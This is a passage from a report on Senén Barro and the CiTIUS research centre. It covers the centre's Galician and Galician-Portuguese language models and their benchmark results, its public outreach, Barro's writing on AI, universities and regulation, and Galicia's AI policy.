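The first Carballo models are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025 the team moved to Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. *Continued Pretraining and Interpretability-Based Evaluation for Low-Resource Languages* (Rodríguez, Paniagua Suárez and colleagues, 2025) describes six versions of it, trained to find out what kind of text worked best. The largest corpus had between 16 and 20 billion words in five languages (the paper's figures are inconsistent). The small corpora had about 350 million words, two thirds of them in carefully chosen Galician. Three of the versions trained on small corpora were also trained on instructions, such as questions with their answers.

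The results below compare the Bloom-based Carballo of 2024 with four of the models that were either built on Llama or left unchanged. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | Carballo 2024 | Llama 3.1, unchanged | Large corpus | Small corpus | Small corpus with Galician instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (chance 25%) | 23% | 81% | 32% | 43% | 56% |
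| Science questions (chance 25%) | 26% | 32% | 31% | 30% | 31% |
| Story endings (chance 50%) | 62% | 68% | 71% | 66% | 69% |
| Translation (BLEU) | 11.8 | 2.6 | 20.8 | 14.7 | 22.7 |

Extra training in Galician greatly improved translation but damaged reading comprehension. Models often lose old abilities while learning new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Adding instructions limited the loss. Rodríguez and colleagues describe the best small models as close to the original Llama, which is fair for stories and science but generous for reading, where the score fell by 25 points. The table also weakens the one success claimed for the 2024 models. Carballo had scored 36% on the science questions, but the same model scored 26% here, so how researchers run and score the test can matter more than the difference between models.

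Rodríguez and colleagues found that all the adapted models they checked by hand wrote much better Galician than the original model. This is plausible, since the extra training was meant to improve their Galician. But each of the four native speakers who did the checking assessed a different model, so a strict reader could make one model look worse than another. Automatic scores agreed poorly with human judgement, so the research also needs good tests for Galician. *IberoBench*, by Baucells, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, introduced a shared set of tests for Iberian languages, to which CiTIUS researchers contributed. The 2025 paper added three more for Galician.

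### Galician with Portuguese

Barro also co-authored separate work that treats Galician and Portuguese together. *A Galician-Portuguese Generative Model* (Gamallo, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) describes Carvalho, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on more than 6 billion words in the two languages. The University of Évora in Portugal helped to build it, and Barro is the last of the paper's thirteen authors. *Enhancing Large Language Models for Underrepresented Varieties* (Rodríguez, Gamallo and colleagues, 2025) repeats the experiment with Llama 3.1, and Barro is again listed last. In many fields the last author is a senior member of the team, but we can't tell from this how much of the work Barro did.

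The later paper reports that training on both Galician and Portuguese improved writing and task performance, especially when the texts were well chosen. Portuguese is an obvious source of extra data because it shares medieval roots and much of its grammar with Galician. Using it is also politically delicate, because some Galicians regard their language as a form of Portuguese and want to bring the spelling closer to it, while the Royal Galician Academy and the Xunta, which pays for part of Nós, treat Galician as a separate language. The paper takes a middle position, calling them distinct varieties within one system.

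Proxecto Nós' *Llama-Carvalho-PT-GL_3.6M* describes a version of the larger Carvalho model that translates from English into Galician. The team tried sets of 30,000 to 3.6 million sentence pairs, and the largest gave the best results. For translation from Spanish, which is much closer to Galician, a smaller set worked best. The English-to-Galician model averaged 39 on BLEU, but three native speakers judged only 47% of its translations of 74 test sentences correct. It could save a translator time, but someone would have to check its translations.

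### From ILENIA to ALIA

Nós is now part of ALIA, the Spanish government's programme to build public AI resources for the country's languages. Proxecto Nós has also made two more specialised models, one for scientific text, described in *Carballo Science*, and one for legal text. The project warns that both can produce incorrect statements and that nobody should rely on them for important decisions.

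The science model is built on Salamandra, which the Barcelona Supercomputing Center originally trained on data that included Galician. Salamandra fits the aim of independence better than the Llama models do, because a Spanish public institution chose its initial training data and terms of use. Meta made those choices for Llama, although anyone can download and adapt it.

At a forum in Santiago in 2026, three companies presented products that use the project's resources. According to CiTIUS's *The ALIA Forum promotes the transfer of AI in Galician*, Imaxin has a platform for judging machine translation, OSIX has a tool for assessing written and spoken Galician, and Dimensiona has a voice assistant for public information. Barro said of ALIA that "we are in charge of ensuring that Galician shines there", and that companies were indispensable to it. The products came out of the project's own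 call for collaboration, and the announcement gives no figures for users or sales. They show that companies can build on the models, but it is too early to say whether the products have a market.

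## Barro's public teaching and his voice in AI research policy

CiTIUS also spends a good deal of effort explaining AI to people who will never read its papers. Communication is one of the seven parts of its strategic plan for 2024 to 2027. CiTIUS reported these attendance figures for its main events of 2024:

| Event | Date | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| School visits | Whole year | 532 pupils |
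| PROPOR, a conference on language technology for Portuguese and Galician | 12–15 March | Almost 150 registered |
| Open day for USC students | 30 April | About 70 registered |
| Citizens' AI week | 14–19 October | No figure |
| ECAI 2024, the European AI conference | 19–24 October | More than 1,600 |
| Ciencia Singular open day | 23 November | Almost 300 |

The pupils ranged from infant classes to the last years of secondary school, and there were nearly twice as many as in 2023. Researchers show them demonstrations suited to their age, partly in the hope that some will choose a scientific career.

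Ciencia Singular is a joint open day of five USC research centres. The figure of almost 300 visitors probably covers CiTIUS alone, because the centre gives it alongside a description of its own activities. Every place was taken. Thirty people from the centre volunteered, about one for every ten visitors, so the event is a labour-intensive way to reach the public, but probably a good one.

The ninth edition took place on 8 November 2025. USC's *The 9th edition of Ciencia Singular opens the doors of cutting-edge research* (2025) said hundreds of people would visit the five centres. According to USC's programme, *Xornada de Portas Abertas*, CiTIUS offered an AI that learns by playing games, a tour of the robotics laboratory, a virtual-reality journey among molecules and a portable device that detects people and faces. Nearly all of this showed what the technology can do. The citizens' AI week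 of 2024 gave more room to its risks. It included a panel on the ethical, legal, economic and cultural questions, as well as talks and a magic show on the history of AI.

Popular science about AI goes out of date quickly. At a public science night in September 2024, CiTIUS ran a workshop on teaching language models about cause and effect. It described a grasp of causality as essential to common sense and still missing from tools like ChatGPT. The claim that these tools lacked it was debatable then and is no longer true of the best models.

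The centre counted 284 media appearances in 2024. Members of the Intelligent Systems Group, which Barro founded, contributed to almost 70 popular articles in newspapers, magazines and websites. Barro gave talks on AI in medicine to a national meeting of surgeons in June and to a summer course in Navarre in August.

### The European conference in Santiago

Barro chaired the organising committees of ECAI 2024, held in Santiago, and ECAI 2020, which was due to be held there before the pandemic forced it online. An organising committee deals with the venue, the money and the events around the conference, while a separate programme committee chooses the papers. Barro can therefore take credit for bringing Europe's main AI conference to a small city and for the accompanying citizens' week, but not for the conference's scientific programme.

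The conference marked fifty years since the first European meeting on AI, in Brighton in 1974. Barro used the anniversary to defend public research. He said that Europe had contributed a great deal to AI over several decades, "above all through public effort", and that this effort had been indispensable.

### Is AI the new electricity?

In *Intelixencia artificial*, the booklet for a 2023 lecture series by the Royal Galician Academy of Sciences, Barro discussed a claim by Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher at Stanford, that AI would transform almost every industry, as electricity did a century ago. Barro thought this perhaps exaggerated, but he had no doubt that AI was on its way to being one of the technologies that most change the economy and society, and possibly the one that changes them most.

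His argument is mainly historical. AI got its name in 1956, and early optimism gave way to slow progress. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, expert systems, which reason from knowledge supplied by people, saved some companies money but again achieved less than promised. Machine learning changed this because it is much easier to let a system learn a task from data than to write down how to do it. But developers need data that can be hard to get, and the finished system may be unable to explain its decisions. Within little more than a decade, people were using such systems routinely at home and at work.

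People usually attribute the AI boom to better algorithms, more computing power and more data. Barro also credited investment, above all by very large companies. He wrote that these companies invest only once they can see how to earn the money back, but that without them AI would be almost where it was ten years before.

As evidence of AI's future impact, he cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI could add between 2.6 and 4.4 trillion dollars a year to the world economy. The estimate is weak evidence, since McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI and was estimating potential gains. Barro also did not compare AI's spread or its effect on productivity with those of electricity. But the text is a four-page introduction to other people's lectures, and its cautious answer has held up, though if anything he was wrong to suspect Ng of exaggerating.

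His views on public and private money are compatible, because public institutions paid for decades of research when nobody could sell the results, and companies then paid to build the systems at scale. But the two views have different implications for policy. If public research was indispensable, a government has good reason to fund a centre like CiTIUS. A regional centre with an income of 7 million euros a year, however, has to choose work that doesn't depend on matching company investment if that investment now decides who leads.

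Another speaker in the series, Verónica Bolón Canedo of the University of A Coruña, argued in her summary for the booklet for "green AI", which includes methods efficient enough for any researcher with an ordinary computer to do leading work. Hers is the best reply to Barro's point about investment, though she was not answering him, because she questions whether AI research has to be so expensive. So far, CiTIUS's work on Galician supports both of them. Its researchers adapted language models at a small fraction of the cost of building them, but the best of those models exist only because Meta had already paid to develop Llama.

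### Can machines think?

In 2026 Barro published a book for general readers, *Can Machines Think?*. CiTIUS's *“Can machines think?” Senén Barro presents his new essay on artificial intelligence* announced its launch at a Santiago bookshop on 4 March. The book covers what AI is and where it came from, how brains resemble and differ from computers, and how far machines can go in learning and making decisions.

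He took the same subject to the University of Porto on 26 March. The abstract, DCC's *Can Machines Think?* (2026), adds the questions of whether AI is truly intelligent and whether machines will reach superintelligence, meaning abilities well beyond people's. On 15 October he spoke in Pontedeume, a small Galician town, where a local cultural society had invited him. Código Cero's *Senén Barro falará hoxe en Pontedeume de IA e capacidade (tecnolóxica)* (2026) said he would assess what AI can really do and discuss how to use it safely, rationally and democratically.

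The publicity for the book and the talks does not give his answers, but it does include one idea that he had already used in a talk to legal philosophers in March 2024. According to the Porto abstract, machines give better and better answers, but the questions, "especially the most fundamental ones", remain ours. This is out of date as a statement about ability, since AI systems now propose hypotheses and choose experiments. It holds up better as a statement about responsibility, because people still have to decide which questions matter to them, even if a machine could suggest good ones.

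Most of Barro's public writing has appeared in the press. According to DCC's biography, he has written more than 500 media articles, including popular science and opinion pieces, and more than 300 scientific publications.

### Universities, talent and technology transfer

Barro set out his views on universities at some length in 2017, two years before he took over CiTIUS. In *El debate de la Universidad desde el marco de la agencialización*, Rubio Arostegui (2017) put the same questions to him and to Vicent J. Martínez, an astronomer at the University of Valencia. The two answered separately and often disagreed.

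Barro's main complaint was about governance. He said that Spanish academics were ahead of the laws they worked under. In his view, the system was slow, gave universities too little real autonomy, and often left their leaders captive to internal interest groups. He also thought that quality control had turned into excessive bureaucracy. He argued that paperwork doesn't make better teachers, and that education can't be better than the staff who provide it.

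Martínez agreed about the bureaucracy but gave much more weight to money. After the 2008 crisis, he said, governments cut research budgets and scholarships, raised fees, and for a time let universities replace only one in ten departing staff members. This is a serious objection to putting governance first, because even a university with excellent rules can't recruit without posts to fill. Barro did hold governments responsible for ensuring that able students could afford to study, starting in the early years of school.

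They also disagreed about inbreeding, the habit of hiring a university's own graduates. Barro said that universities did not set out to do this but lacked ways to bring in outsiders. He worried more about mediocrity, saying that mediocre people don't improve by moving and that excellent people are no worse for working where they trained, as long as they have some experience elsewhere.

Martínez wanted to change how universities select professors. He proposed creating posts that are not tied to promoting existing staff and rewarding people who move. He compared this to a football club that trains its own players but also makes good signings. At his own university, only 1.2% of the teaching staff came from abroad, compared with about 38% at Edinburgh.

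Martínez's argument is stronger. Barro is right that an inside candidate may be the best one, but a university can find that out only by seriously comparing the candidate with outsiders. The singular centres address only part of the problem, because their outside committees choose mostly among people who already hold posts at USC, and the university's ordinary procedures decide who gets those posts.

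The younger researchers at CiTIUS have been more international. In 2024 foreigners from 17 countries were writing 23 of its 73 doctoral theses. Its doctoral students made eleven research stays, mostly abroad, and the centre received 44 visiting researchers, up from 28 the year before. Keeping such researchers is harder. Nine of its twelve postdoctoral researchers had project-funded contracts, which end when the funding runs out.

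On university rankings, Barro preferred a country with generally good universities to one that pushes a few into the world elite and neglects the rest. But he also thought treating them all alike would make them average, and that the best deserved extra support. This is close to the thinking behind the singular centres.

Barro gave Spanish universities a very low passing mark for technology transfer. They produced more than 70% of Spain's scientific output, and Spain produced more than 3.5% of the world's, but their record on patents, research contracts and new companies was much weaker. Martínez agreed that transfer mattered and blamed cuts in research spending for holding it back. Alejandro Ramos Soto, co-founder of InVerbis Analytics, gave a more practical reason in the Academy's 2023 series. He said a published algorithm becomes a product only after someone finds suitable data, customers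 and a business model.

Barro spoke from experience. He had helped to found InVerbis and Situm, and at the time of the interview he was still president of RedEmprendia, the network for university entrepreneurship. His official biographies date his presidency from 2010, but he may have held it since 2008, when he was still rector, the date given in both Rubio Arostegui's biographical note and Fundación Bankinter's *Senén Barro*.

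According to USC's 2025 open-day programme, CiTIUS has produced three spin-off companies and more than 60 jobs. That is respectable but not unusual for the university. CRETUS, its centre for environmental technologies, was slightly smaller and also had three spin-offs, while CiMUS, the centre for molecular medicine, had more than twice as many people and seven spin-offs.

In 2017 Barro said that a university has a single mission, "the permanent improvement of society through knowledge". In his foreword to the CiTIUS report for 2024, he gives the centre's mission as the permanent improvement of society through intelligent technologies. He very probably wrote both statements, and seems to have reused the wording of the first in the second.

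Barro also wrote the introduction to a collection of 24 papers on universities' digital transformation after the pandemic, published by Studia XXI (2022).

### Regulation, inequality and dependence on large companies

Barro supports regulating AI. In the 2023 chapter he welcomed the European Union's commitment to trustworthy AI and its plan for a binding law, the AI Act, then still under negotiation. He also praised Spain for taking the lead by creating AESIA, a state agency to supervise AI. The agency was small for that task. A ministry official who spoke in the same series said it had an initial budget of 5 million euros, with 23 staff in 2023 and 41 planned from 2024.

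Barro wants governments to act partly for economic reasons. *Senén Barro joins the Elcano Royal Institute's Scientific Council*, an undated CiTIUS notice probably from 2021, quotes him on how technology affects jobs, education and health. He said that digital technologies amplify inequality if left to themselves, "so we cannot stand by and watch their development and application".

Luis Alberto Otero, an economist at USC, was more optimistic in the 2023 series. By one well-known method, 38% of jobs in Galicia were at risk of automation, but the share was lower if one looked at the separate tasks within each job. Otero expected technology to create more work than it destroyed. Otero and Barro could both be right, because the total number of jobs can rise even if the people who lose theirs do not get the new ones. This is the kind of effect that worried Barro.

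He returned to the law in *¿Qué le pide la inteligencia artificial al derecho?* (Barro Ameneiro, 2025), which grew out of his March 2024 talk. The title, "What does artificial intelligence ask of the law?", reverses the more usual question of what the law should demand of AI. Luis de Salvador of the Spanish data protection agency had pointed out in the Academy's series that European data protection law applies to what an organisation does with personal data, whatever technology it uses. Part of the law that AI needs therefore already exists.

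Barro's 2023 chapter describes Europe's dependence on foreign companies but doesn't propose a remedy. He wrote that the money of very large companies had driven the AI boom. CiTIUS, as an institution, argued for independence when it announced its first Galician model.

DCC lists Proxecto Nós among the projects Barro leads, and he gave a talk on it in Porto on the same day as his lecture. In the 2023 series he left the subject to his colleague Pablo Gamallo, who warned that Galician risked falling further behind languages with more resources.

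### Galicia's AI policy and who advised on it

In 2023 Julián Cerviño, head of the Xunta's technology agency, described a planned regional law that would set common rules for how the administration designs, buys and uses AI, and give citizens binding rights over the systems it uses. The Galician parliament passed it as Law 2/2025. The state had meanwhile chosen Galicia's bid to host AESIA in A Coruña.

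The largest investment is the AI Factory at CESGA, the supercomputing centre in Santiago. AI Factories are a European programme that gives companies and researchers access to powerful computers and help in using them. The Spanish government is contributing 24 million euros and the Xunta 17 million, and EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing body, is matching their total with 41 million. The Xunta's share is about seven times its four-year grant to CiTIUS. CiTIUS should benefit, since it has already trained language models at CESGA.

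Barro is a prominent voice on AI in Galicia, but CiTIUS is one of two strong centres there. The other, CITIC in A Coruña, is larger. Of the thirteen speakers in the Academy's series, three came from CiTIUS and three from the University of A Coruña. CITIC also does a good deal of public work. In its report for 2024, it highlighted its projects with non-profit organisations, including a research network on technology for people who need assistance. In its 2025 report, it devoted 24 of 120 pages to communication and responsible research, more than to any other subject.

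There is no known record of Barro or CiTIUS advising on Law 2/2025, the AI Factory or Spain's national AI strategy, so this report does not credit him for any of them. The closest thing to a link is a study of the ethical and legal needs of AI, which the Xunta prepared with the Galician universities through a body called Nodo galicIA. USC is one of those universities, and CiTIUS would have been an obvious place to ask. Cerviño mentioned the study in connection with the region's early work but named neither the centre nor its director.

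Barro has held posts from which he could give advice. He chaired the information technology group of the Spanish rectors' conference from 2003 to 2005, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Senén Barro* lists him as the conference's vice-president from 2008 to 2010. Both posts came with his position as rector, and he left the vice-presidency in the month his successor took office.

The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, later appointed him to its scientific council, where he was to work mainly on technology and the economy. The council is consultative and has about a hundred members, including academics, policymakers and serving ambassadors. In 2024 he also joined the scientific advisory committee of the CSIC, Spain's national research council. Both appointments show that other institutions value his judgement, but no known policy decision can be traced to his advice in either post.

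He also has access to people in government. José Luis Escrivá, then Spain's minister for digital transformation, visited CiTIUS in June 2024 and praised its work and the wider AI community in Galicia. But his ministry had already awarded the centre its two industry chairs.
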